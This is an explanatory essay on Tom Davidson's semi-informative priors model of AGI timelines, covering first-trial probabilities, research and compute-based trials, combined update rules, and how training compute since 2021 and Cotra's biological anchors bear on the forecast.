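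Technologies that researchers were still seeking in 2020 provide a check on the method. If a serious research effort justifies a certain chance of AGI, similar efforts should justify similar chances for other technologies. A commenter on the announcement mentioned mind reading and medicine that extends lives faster than people age, and Davidson agreed that the framework could apply to them. Adding up these chances might then predict implausibly many world-changing inventions. Davidson supposes that fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020. He calculates that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100 if the expected number to arrive within ten years is below 0.5, and below 1/300 if the expected number is below 0.25. Anyone who accepted the stricter limit would have to treat his central estimate as a maximum, although he puts little trust in the exact numbers.

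Davidson gets another upper limit from technologies that transformed work and society. He assumes that history contains two such transformations and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one possible cause of the next transformation, so its chance must be smaller than the total. This gives a limit of 1/130. The calculation quantifies a common objection, that AGI would change too much to be realistic. But two cases are weak evidence for a base rate, and Davidson acknowledges that no past development may be comparable to AGI.

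The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long notable conjectures had stayed open and found that an unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year. Davidson considers this class the least informative of the four because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

That rate now looks out of date. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. At 1/170 a year, a hundred conjectures would produce about 0.3 resolutions in that time. The two sets of problems differ, but even in djbinder's set, no earlier year had more than four resolutions. The old rate, which describes mathematics done by people, is still a fair guide to what someone in 1956 should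 have expected. The new rate is evidence about AI, so a forecaster who used it to raise the first-trial probability and then updated again on AI's success in mathematics would count the same results twice.

Academic reviewers of the report proposed further classes, such as ancient ambitions (immortality, turning lead into gold) and the time from the first idea of a machine to a working one, as from Babbage to Turing in computing. Davidson does not work out the first-trial probabilities these would imply. He calls the arguments from his own four classes "fairly weak" and combines them by judgement. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and says that a reasonable person could draw estimates from the same classes that differ from his by a factor of three or more.

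That range implies a probability of AGI by 2036 of between 1.5% and 8.9%. To update to 50%, a forecaster starting at the top of the range needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, compared with about 23 from the central estimate and about 66 from the bottom.

### Why 64 years of failure change so little

People who doubt that AGI will arrive soon often point out that researchers have tried and failed to build it for decades. In Davidson's model, the strength of this argument depends on how likely success seemed at the start. The table compares the forecast for the sixteen years to 2036 with what it would be if the forecaster ignored the failures. It uses calendar-year trials, a 1956 start and α = 1.

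| First-trial probability | Chance in 1956 of no AGI by 2020 | AGI within 16 years, ignoring the failures | AGI by 2036, counting the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 98% | 0.53% | 0.52% |

A forecaster who began with Laplace's rule would be very surprised by the lack of AGI by 2020 and would have to revise her forecast drastically. One who began with 1/300 would have thought it 82% likely that AGI would not arrive by then, so its absence only lowers her forecast from 5.1% to 4.2%. A forecast that began with 1/1000 barely changes.

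In this model, the failure to develop AGI since 1956 rules out very high forecasts, because even a first-trial probability close to 1 gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it cannot justify a very low forecast. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2036 a 1% chance must have thought, before research began, that it would probably take more than a thousand years, and she needs an argument for that belief other than that record of failure.

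On the same figures, the failure to build AGI between 1956 and 2020 is about 1.5 times as likely under a first-trial probability of 1/1000 as under 1/100. A forecaster who gave the two equal weight in 1956 should therefore have moved only to 61% on 1/1000 and 39% on 1/100 by 2020. The failure is about 40 times as likely under 1/100 as under Laplace's rule, which is strong evidence against starting with Laplace's rule.

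For a forecaster who thinks AGI may be impossible, starting with a lower first-trial probability can lead to a higher forecast. In his replies to comments, Davidson gives the example of a forecaster who starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. Past failures to develop AGI raise her probability of impossibility above 90%, and her forecast for 2036 falls below 2%. If she had used a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, her probability of impossibility would have risen only to 29%, and her forecast would be 6.3%.

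The reader who defended Laplace's rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* also suspected that the report counted the same evidence twice. He argued that we know AGI is a "highly ambitious" goal because nobody has reached it in 65 years, so lowering the first-trial probability for that reason and then updating on the failures uses them twice. Davidson replied that it would have been fair to call AGI highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour, and that he had struggled to find reference classes supporting first-trial probabilities above 1/50. But he conceded that knowing AGI hadn't been achieved may have influenced his range and made it too conservative.

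That concession matters more than the update. Removing the 64 failures from the central case would raise the forecast by less than one percentage point. If hindsight led Davidson to choose 1/300 instead of 1/100, it cut the forecast by more than half.

### Constant chances and first trials

The model assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, although the forecaster's estimate of that chance falls as failures accumulate. The history of electric lighting suggests that this assumption is unrealistic. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made a light bulb, however many of them had tried. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy produced electric light that was expensive and did not last, and dozens of designs came before Thomas Edison's. As materials and theory improved, success went from impossible to nearly inevitable. A constant chance is realistic for at most a short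 period near the end, such as Edison's search through thousands of plant materials for a good filament.

A similar objection applies to the idea of a first trial. Nobody can say in what year people first tried to make a light bulb, and knowing the chance of success in that year wouldn't help much in estimating the chance a century later.

Davidson accepts that the assumption is false and argues that it hardly affects the result. A forecaster who thinks AGI was out of reach in the first decade can start counting in 1966, although he admits that the chance would really have risen gradually. She can also drop the trials altogether and treat the model as a distribution over the total number of years that AGI takes. With α = 1, the probability that it arrives in year n is approximately

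> P(n) ≈ β / (β + n)²

where β is γ − 1, or 299 in the central case. The first-trial probability is then just a compact way of expressing a 25% chance within a century, or an even chance within 299 years. This seems a good answer to the complaint about first trials. It leaves a problem with the shape of the distribution, because P(n) is highest when n is 1, which makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI.

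To deal with that, Davidson considers a conjunctive model, in which AGI requires several separate achievements, such as human-level vision, language and planning. Each has its own unknown difficulty, and AGI arrives when all of them are complete. Take two achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of completing either one within n years is n/(99 + n), which is 39.3% after 64 years and 44.7% after 80. Squaring these gives the chance of completing both: 15.4% by 2020 and 20.0% by 2036. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is

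> (20.0 − 15.4) / (100 − 15.4) = 5.4%

This is slightly higher than the original 4.2%. Both models give AGI about a 25% chance in the first century, but the conjunctive one puts more of that chance in the later decades. With a hundred achievements, the forecast rises to 6.9%.

Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps in order. With ten steps, its yearly chance of AGI starts much lower than the original model's and overtakes it after about fifty years. After that, the two chances stay within a factor of two of each other.

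These results depend on keeping the 25% fixed. Someone who thinks the number of steps makes AGI less likely to arrive within a century has to lower the forecast separately. Davidson says he had already allowed for this when he chose 1/300.

These estimates also depend on assuming nothing about how many steps remain. In the conjunctive calculation, the forecaster knows only that at least one achievement was missing in 2020. If she knew that three independent achievements were missing and used Laplace's rule for each, her forecast for 2036 would be 0.8% instead of 20%. It would also be 0.8% if researchers had already completed 997 out of 1,000, because she treats the achievements as independent and so learns nothing about the last three from the others. Critics who are confident that several breakthroughs are still missing therefore have a valid reason to reject the 4.2%. But that reason is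 a claim about the state of AI, which Davidson deliberately left out, so they should defend it as evidence for an update.

Davidson expects other reasonable distributions to change the forecast by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this is inconclusive. The choice of γ can change it by much more. In an academic review, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) contrasted papers that set out their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout, so that readers have to search for them. Another reviewer objected to expressing such deep uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, yet a sensible person might bet differently on them. The reviewer preferred a set of weighted probabilities, and also worried about factors that nobody had thought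 to include. Davidson answered that a single number is adequate for someone who wants to maximise expected value, and agreed that his results were only one perspective.

The reference classes are also vague. A slightly easier or harder definition of AGI should change the forecast, but it might not change whether people consider AGI "ambitious" or "transformative". Davidson acknowledges this and proposes testing the whole method by collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and checking whether the resulting probabilities match how many of them arrived.

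## Adjusting the AGI prior for research effort and computing power

With calendar-year trials, 1957 and 2019 count as equal attempts at AGI, although only a handful of people worked on AI in 1957 and about 22,400 researchers published work on it in 2019. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with two other definitions of a trial. The first is a 1% rise in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI, and the second is a 1% rise in the most computing power yet used to train a single AI system. His central forecast for AGI by 2036 rises from about 4% to 8% with the first definition and to 15% with the second.

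### Counting research instead of years

To justify counting percentage rises, Davidson borrows a model of research-driven progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

> dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find. Davidson assumes that φ is below 1. If φ were 1, a growing workforce would make technology improve at an ever faster percentage rate, but in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while the technologies they worked on improved at a roughly steady rate.

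Let R be the total researcher-years so far. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

> A = k × R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k is a constant

A 1% rise in R therefore always improves the technology by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2 and the improvement is about 2%. Davidson then assumes that every 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so the chance is also the same for every 1% rise in total research.

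Davidson adopts that last assumption, which growth economics does not supply, because his uncertainty about how much research AGI will take spans several orders of magnitude. Giving every researcher-year the same chance of producing AGI would concentrate nearly all the probability in about twenty years of a fast-growing field. It would also leave a forecaster as confident as ever of success in the next year, even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort had failed.

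He derives the first-trial probability for the new trials from the one for the old trials. He assumes that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as before. For AI he uses 11%, based on an AI Index report which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades.

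At 4.3% growth, total research rises by 1% about 4.2 times a year, and at 11% it does so about 10.5 times. Each year of AI research then counts as roughly 2.5 years of ordinary research. The 64 years to 2020 become 159, and the sixteen years to 2036 become 40. With the central first-trial probability of 1/300, the two forecasts are

> calendar years: 16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%
>
> researcher-years: 40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8.0%

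The number of future trials rises by a factor of 2.5, but the forecast only doubles because the number of past failures also rises. Further increases in the growth rate raise the forecast by less and less. At any constant growth rate, a fifth of all trials between 1956 and 2036 fall in the last sixteen years, so the forecast cannot exceed 20%. Growth of 21% a year, the highest rate Davidson considers, gives a forecast of 11%.

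The lowest growth figure he considers, 3%, gives a forecast of 3.2%, which is below the calendar-year forecast. Papers are only a stand-in for researchers, and in OECD data, AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019 but by only 3% a year in the last decade of that period. Doubling the 4.3% chosen for a typical field would cut the forecast to 5.1%.

Failures count for more here, so the inputs that control how the forecaster learns from them matter more too. The central forecast of 8% rises to 10% if the count starts in 2000 and falls to 6% with half a virtual success instead of one. Davidson treats these two changes as cancelling out.

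### Counting computing power

For the computing version, Davidson defines X as the number of doublings of the largest training run that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 over seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings while total research roughly doubled. Davidson uses 5 as his central value for X and also tries 1 and 10.

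Total research takes about 16.5 years to double in a typical field, so with X at 5, each doubling of training compute counts as about 3.3 years of ordinary research. Davidson starts the count at the computing one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 10^11, and OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP), at a cost of about $4.6 million. The lower price and higher spending together amount to about 59 doublings, or 193 years of ordinary research.

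He assumes that the price falls by another factor of 100 by 2036 and makes two guesses about the cost of the largest training run that year. A run costing $100 million would mean 11 more doublings, worth 37 years, and one costing $100 billion would mean 21, worth 69 years.

> $100 million: 37 / (299 + 193 + 37) = 7%
>
> $100 billion: 69 / (299 + 193 + 69) = 12%

Averaging these gives just under 10%. The rest of the rise to 15% comes from comparisons with biology. Davidson uses a colleague's median estimate that matching the human brain requires 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, a person's brain would perform about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. He also uses Cotra's estimate that animals' nervous systems performed a total of 10^41 FLOP over the course of evolution.

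His "lifetime anchor" gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run reaches 10^24 FLOP. The "evolutionary anchor" puts the 50% point at 10^41 FLOP. It also rules out AGI before training runs reached 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks, because developers would need at least that long to test and debug an AGI system. A third version gives an 80% chance that the requirement lies between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, with that probability spread evenly over the factors of ten in the range.

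| Method | Counting starts | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 1956 | 7% | 12% |
| Lifetime anchor | 1956 | 9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 10^21 FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread | 10^21 FLOP | 15% | 28% |

The evolutionary anchor gives higher forecasts than the lifetime anchor, even though its 50% point is at 10^17 times as much computing. This is because it starts counting failures late, at 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 was only about 2.5 factors of ten above that, so hardly any failures have accumulated. If a $100 million run adds 3.3 factors of ten, the chance of AGI is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. Davidson weights the four methods equally, which puts half the weight on a late start, and he says this is the main reason his central figure rises to 15%.

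Applying the late start to the lifetime anchor would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 much further, to 30–50%, but he rejects this combination. It puts half of all the probability into the three factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, which he considers far too confident for such speculative estimates. Even in the versions he keeps, he does not literally believe any of the biological hypotheses. He uses them because their results are broadly similar to those of his other methods.

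### Updates and changes of model

Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 8% roughly doubles the odds, and raising it to 15% multiplies them by about four. In the second case, the exchange-rate method contributes a factor of 2.4 and the biological anchors a further 1.7. The factors of two and four come from alternative ways of counting the same effort, so multiplying them together would count it twice.

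Whether the factor of two is a likelihood ratio depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Suppose she already thought that progress depends on total research and expected AI to grow like a typical field. If she then learns that AI has been growing by 11% a year and will continue to, her odds double, and the factor of two is a likelihood ratio. She thinks more research makes AGI more likely, so she should expect such growth more often in worlds where AGI arrives by 2036.

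A forecaster who thinks only the passing of time matters gets a ratio of 1 from the same growth figures, so those figures cannot justify Davidson's switch from calendar years to researcher-years. The only observation in his calculation that helps decide between the two models is that AGI had not arrived by 2020, and it slightly favours calendar years. With the central inputs, the chance of no AGI by then was 82% if trials are calendar years and 65% if they are researcher-years.

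Some of the factor of four comes from a prediction about spending. With the exchange-rate method, assuming a $100 billion training run instead of a $100 million one nearly doubles the odds. As of 2021, nobody had spent either amount on a training run.

The computing version also relies on knowledge that Davidson's isolated forecaster is not supposed to have, because people came to see computing power as a main driver of progress partly by watching what happened when researchers trained larger models. Davidson acknowledges this and treats the idea as an addition to what the forecaster knows, much as he does with the ImageNet result. A commenter on Epoch AI's guide to the model complained of "post-hoc dickering over what constitutes a 'trial'". This complaint seems unfair to the researcher-year version, which follows from a standard growth model and one stated assumption. It applies more strongly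 to the computing version, since the results of AI research made computing power look like the right thing to count.

### Combining the rules

The simple average of Davidson's central forecasts from the three kinds of trial is 8%. He calls each complete set of inputs an update rule. For his final estimate, he assigns initial weights to several rules and to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then multiplies each weight by the probability of no AGI by 2020 under that rule, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

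He at first thought this reweighting was optional, but he uses an example to explain why it is necessary. Suppose a button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and Alex gives each possibility a weight of 50%. If Alex never changes the weights, he puts the chance of a sound at 25% on every press, and therefore the chance of at least one sound in three presses at 58%. That is higher than the 50% chance he gives to the button being able to make a sound at all.

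The table shows the central case. Davidson's published inputs include the initial weights and a largest training run of $1 billion in 2036. The other columns follow from those inputs.

| Rule | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 | Contribution to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 points |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 points |
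| Computing, X = 5 | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% | 0.4 points |
| Computing, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 points |
| Computing, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% | 2.9 points |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 7.5%, which Davidson rounds to 8%. Without reweighting, the result would be only about a quarter of a percentage point higher. Reweighting matters more for rules that made AGI by 2020 likely. If a forecaster splits her weight equally between the calendar-year rule and a computing rule with X at 1 and a $100 billion run, reweighting cuts the computing rule's share from 50% to 23% and the forecast from 13% to 8.3%.

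The evolutionary anchor starts with 15% of the weight and supplies nearly 40% of the final forecast of 8%. If Davidson had left it out and divided its weight proportionally among the other rules, the forecast would have been about 5.5%. The forecast therefore depends substantially on an estimate of the computation done by evolution, even though Davidson presents the report as a forecast from the history of research.

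Davidson gives a range of 1% to 18% around the central estimate. The low figure comes from a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on computing rules and a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible. The high figure comes from a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late starting dates and a $100 billion training run. He describes both cases as quite extreme because each combines several inputs that push the forecast in the same direction. For AGI by 2100, the low, central and high cases give 5%, 20% and 35%. The probability rises slowly in later years partly because he assumes that after 2036 spending on the largest training run stops growing and the number of researchers grows by only 4.3% a year.

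### Ruling out AGI by 2025

In 2021 many people who had looked at existing AI systems would have been confident that AGI was more than five years away. Davidson suggests that they condition on no AGI by the end of 2025, just as the model already conditions on none by 2020. This lowers his central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The two figures reveal how much probability the model had put on 2021–2025. If that probability is x, the formula for elapsed time gives

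> (8.0% − x) / (1 − x) = 4.6%, so x = 3.6%

An even spread over the sixteen years would have put only 2.5% there. Starting from the unrounded 7.5% would make x about 3.0%. Epoch AI's guide shows the same early concentration, with about 6% before 2030. Davidson lists such high near-term probabilities among the framework's weaknesses because they don't reflect how far existing systems are from AGI.

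Ruling out the five years reduces the odds of AGI by 2036 to 55% of their previous value. Under the model, the chance of no AGI by 2025 is 55% if AGI arrives by 2036 and 100% if it doesn't. By comparison, 64 years of failure had lowered the calendar-year forecast only from 5.1% to 4.2%. The five years have a larger effect because the deadline stays at 2036, so each year ruled out leaves one fewer in which AGI could arrive in time.

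The end of 2025 has passed without AGI as Davidson defines it. For someone who has made no other update, his central case therefore now gives 4.6%, provided that research and computing have grown as he assumed. Anyone who had already ruled out AGI by the end of 2025 when making their estimate in 2021 does not need to lower it again.

### Evidence the forecast leaves out

Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's own summary, contrasts his approach with Cotra's more detailed model, which draws heavily on evidence from AI research. Besides the research inputs, his isolated forecaster may know that most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle, and that AI became a serious scientific field (in 1956 it might have turned out to be a fad). He deliberately excludes

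- what AI systems can do, and how their abilities compare with people's;
- trends in those abilities;
- estimates of how far researchers have come towards AGI;
- estimates of how much computing power AGI would need;
- comparisons between the design of AI systems and the brain;
- AI researchers' own forecasts;
- physical limits and theorems from computer science.

The biological anchors break the fourth of these rules, and Davidson says they depart somewhat from the spirit of the report. A forecaster who starts from 8% and then updates on Cotra's model would count her estimate of evolution's computation twice.

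Davidson briefly describes how some of the excluded evidence might change the forecast. The limits of 2021 AI systems should lower the probability for the next few years. Surveys of AI researchers gave higher probabilities than his for the coming decades, and Cotra's model gave slightly higher ones. Economic history could raise or lower the probability, since US income per person had grown steadily for 150 years, while models such as Roodman's predict faster growth this century.

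He gives no likelihood ratios for any of this. A forecaster who starts from 8% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 11.5 to reach a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who starts from 4.6%, with the years to 2025 already ruled out, needs a ratio of about 21.

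## The AGI prior and the growth of training compute since 2021

Davidson's computing rules depend on a guess about how much the largest training run of 2036 will cost. His conservative guess is $100 million, his aggressive guess is $100 billion, and the central case of his combined forecast uses $1 billion. He called the low figure conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018, and by 2020 it was within a factor of about 30 of $100 million. He thought $100 billion was plausible only if earlier investment had already paid off.

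He also assumed that prices would fall a hundredfold. If we start from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the three sums would then buy roughly 7 × 10^26, 7 × 10^27 and 7 × 10^29 FLOP.

### The record since 2020

The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026 produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, based on an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second method, which adds the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity, gives the same figure. Both methods rely on the same estimate of chip-hours, which comes largely from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement does little to reduce the uncertainty.

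In five years, spending on the largest training run reached nearly five times Davidson's conservative figure for 2036, and the compute used reached about three quarters of his conservative figure for that year. A dollar bought about 16 times as much compute for Grok 4 as for GPT-3. If prices had fallen steadily at the rate Davidson assumed, a hundredfold over sixteen years, a dollar would have bought only about four times as much by 2025. He therefore underestimated both the fall in prices and the growth in spending.

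According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had earlier estimated that costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. The table extends these trends from GPT-3 for the date when spending reaches $100 million, and from Grok 4 for the other dates.

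| Largest run in 2036 | Training compute | Growth in compute needed from 2020 | Spending gets there | Compute gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6-fold a year | 2022–23 | late 2025 |
| $1 billion | 7 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.9-fold a year | 2026 | 2027 |
| $100 billion | 7 × 10^29 FLOP | 2.5-fold a year | 2029–31 | 2029–30 |

The later dates could slip because growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI found that developers had lengthened their training runs by a factor of 1.4 a year, which accounted for about a third of the growth in compute. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

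Growth may already have slowed, although companies disclose too little to be sure. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that a larger Anthropic run, now postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If that is the next record and compute then grows 3.6-fold a year, the largest run will reach 7 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2031, still five years ahead of Davidson's aggressive assumption.

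### Rerunning the model with the actual figures

A forecaster in 2020 who had known all this would have used the $100 billion figure or something higher. The effect on her forecast is easiest to see in orders of magnitude. From one dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to GPT-3, the largest run grew by about 17.7 orders. In the exchange-rate version of the model, where five doublings of compute count as much as one doubling of total research, Davidson's central first-trial probability is equivalent to an even chance of AGI within the first 27.3 orders. If compute then grows by another m orders,

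> P(AGI) = m / (27.3 + 17.7 + m) = m / (45 + m)

The $100 million run adds 3.3 orders of magnitude of training compute and gives a 7% probability of AGI, while the $100 billion run adds 6.3 and gives 12%. A thousandfold increase in spending therefore raises the probability by only five percentage points.

Greater optimism about the difficulty of AGI raises the forecast only up to a limit. A forecaster who had thought AGI almost certain to come at the start would replace the 27.3 with zero, and her forecast would be m/(17.7 + m). That is 16% for the $100 million run and 26% for the $100 billion run, the most that any first-trial probability can give with a 1956 start. Davidson's most generous exchange rate, in which a doubling of compute counts as much as a doubling of research, already gives 22% for the larger run.

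If compute instead grew fivefold every year until 2036, the largest training run would use 11.2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and the central forecast would rise to 20%. With costs growing 3.5-fold a year, that run would cost about $2 quadrillion, or about twenty times annual world economic output.

Davidson's combined forecast gives only part of its weight to computing rules, so better foresight would change it even less. Replacing his $1 billion training run with a $100 billion one raises the forecast from 7.5% to about 9%, multiplying the odds by 1.2.

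### Past growth as failed trials

Those figures are for someone forecasting in 2020. Since then the largest run has grown by 3.2 orders of magnitude without producing AGI, and the model counts that growth as failure. The chance that the next tenfold increase brings AGI has slipped from 2.2% to 2.0%. The larger effect is that fewer increases remain before 2036. If the largest run that year uses 7 × 10^29 FLOP, 3.1 orders are left, and the forecast is

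> 3.1 / (45 + 3.2 + 3.1) = 6%

which is half of what the same assumption gave in 2020. A forecaster who still expected the largest run of 2036 to use only 7 × 10^26 FLOP would have almost no trials left and would give AGI a 0.2% chance.

If the compute expected by 2036 stays the same, faster growth in the early years lowers today's forecast. If the largest training run had grown by only one order of magnitude since 2020 and the forecaster still expected 7 × 10^29 FLOP by 2036, her forecast would now be 10% instead of 6%.

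Fast growth is also a reason to expect a larger training run in 2036. If someone spends $1 trillion on a run that year, and AI chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports since 2023, the run would use about 10^32 FLOP. The table applies this estimate to the four methods that Davidson averaged.

| Method | $100 billion run, forecast made in 2020 | Same compute, forecast made after Grok 4 | $1 trillion run, forecast made after Grok 4 |
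|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Lifetime anchor | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Even spread | 28% | 16% | 27% |

The last two methods respond more strongly because they start late, at 10^21 FLOP. With such a short record of failure, the highest possible forecast for a $100 billion run would have been 72% in 2020, compared with 26% for the 1956 start. A late start also gives new failures more weight, since the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 more than doubled the record, from 2.5 to 5.7 orders of magnitude.

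Under the even spread, by contrast, the chance of AGI in the next tenfold increase in compute has risen from 4.4% to 5.2%. This distribution puts 80% of the probability between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, and ruling out the bottom of that range raises the probability of the rest. The forecast for 7 × 10^29 FLOP has still fallen, because training compute has already covered half the distance to that level on a log scale.

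### Why the model responds weakly to compute

An 8% forecast for AGI by 2036 could be too low because Davidson expected too little computing, used a model that barely responds to computing, or left out what AI systems can do. He did expect too little computing, but correcting that adds only about 1.5 percentage points. Changing the model has a larger effect. A forecaster who kept the $100 billion run but put all her weight on the even spread would have said 28% in 2020, which is almost five times the odds of the 7.5% forecast. She would make that change because she assumed that AGI probably needs no more computing than evolution did and that failures before 10^21 FLOP are irrelevant, not because any observation about AI required it.

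Davidson's standard distribution represents the first of those beliefs poorly. Because it has a long tail, a forecaster who is confident that some amount of compute will be enough has to put most of the probability far below that amount. In Davidson's example, someone rules out AGI below 10^20 FLOP and is 90% sure that 10^40 will be enough. The model then makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10^23, or by 10^21 if her confidence rises to 95%.

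This is one reason his evolutionary anchor gives only a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much compute as evolution did, where many readers would say 90%. He was also being deliberately cautious. But the 50% figure leaves half the probability above 10^41 FLOP, which no plausible training run could reach before 2036.

Another problem is that the model defines a trial by the compute used in the largest single training run. Davidson would have preferred to use the total compute spent on AI research and development, but the largest run was easier to measure and forecast. The two measures have since diverged. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final run as the last step in a process that includes experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. GPT-5 does not count as a trial under Davidson's definition, because its final run used less compute than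 GPT-4.5's. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report first estimated how much computing AGI would need, a question Davidson mostly set aside. She made several guesses, based on the human brain and on evolution, and combined them in a weighted average. The brain-based guesses differed in how far ahead an AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. She then projected when developers would have that much "effective compute", meaning physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles.

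Cotra's median forecast fell in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander credited her with predicting that larger training runs would drive progress and with coming close on spending and chip prices. He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which compared her assumptions, and those of a 2023 model by Davidson that built on hers, with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figure was 10.7-fold.

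Faster-than-expected algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the error, measured as the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. The rest of the error came from physical computing, including longer training runs, which neither forecaster had modelled.

Cotra's main source was the OpenAI study of ImageNet that Davidson used for his exchange rate. It found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Alexander argues that ImageNet was an easy task with most of its gains already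 made, while frontier AI had much more room to improve. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

A small error in a growth rate compounds quickly. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in her model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering that distance takes 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it is 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

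The same correction has the opposite effect on Davidson's 2021 compute rule. He set the exchange rate, the number of doublings of compute that one doubling of research is worth, by comparing algorithmic gains with the growth of research. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given result halves about 11 times in seven years, roughly the time total research takes to double. The exchange rate would then be about 11 instead of five. With a rate of 10, the highest Davidson tried, the forecast for the $100 million run falls from 7% to 4.4%, and the forecast for the $100 billion run falls from 12% to about 8%.

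Better algorithms push Cotra's date earlier because they make every chip more useful. In Davidson's rule, they only lower the estimated importance of computing relative to research, and the gains themselves never count as trials. Cotra's treatment seems clearly better on this point, because researchers who can train an equally capable system with a third of the computing are closer to AGI even if the largest run stays the same size.

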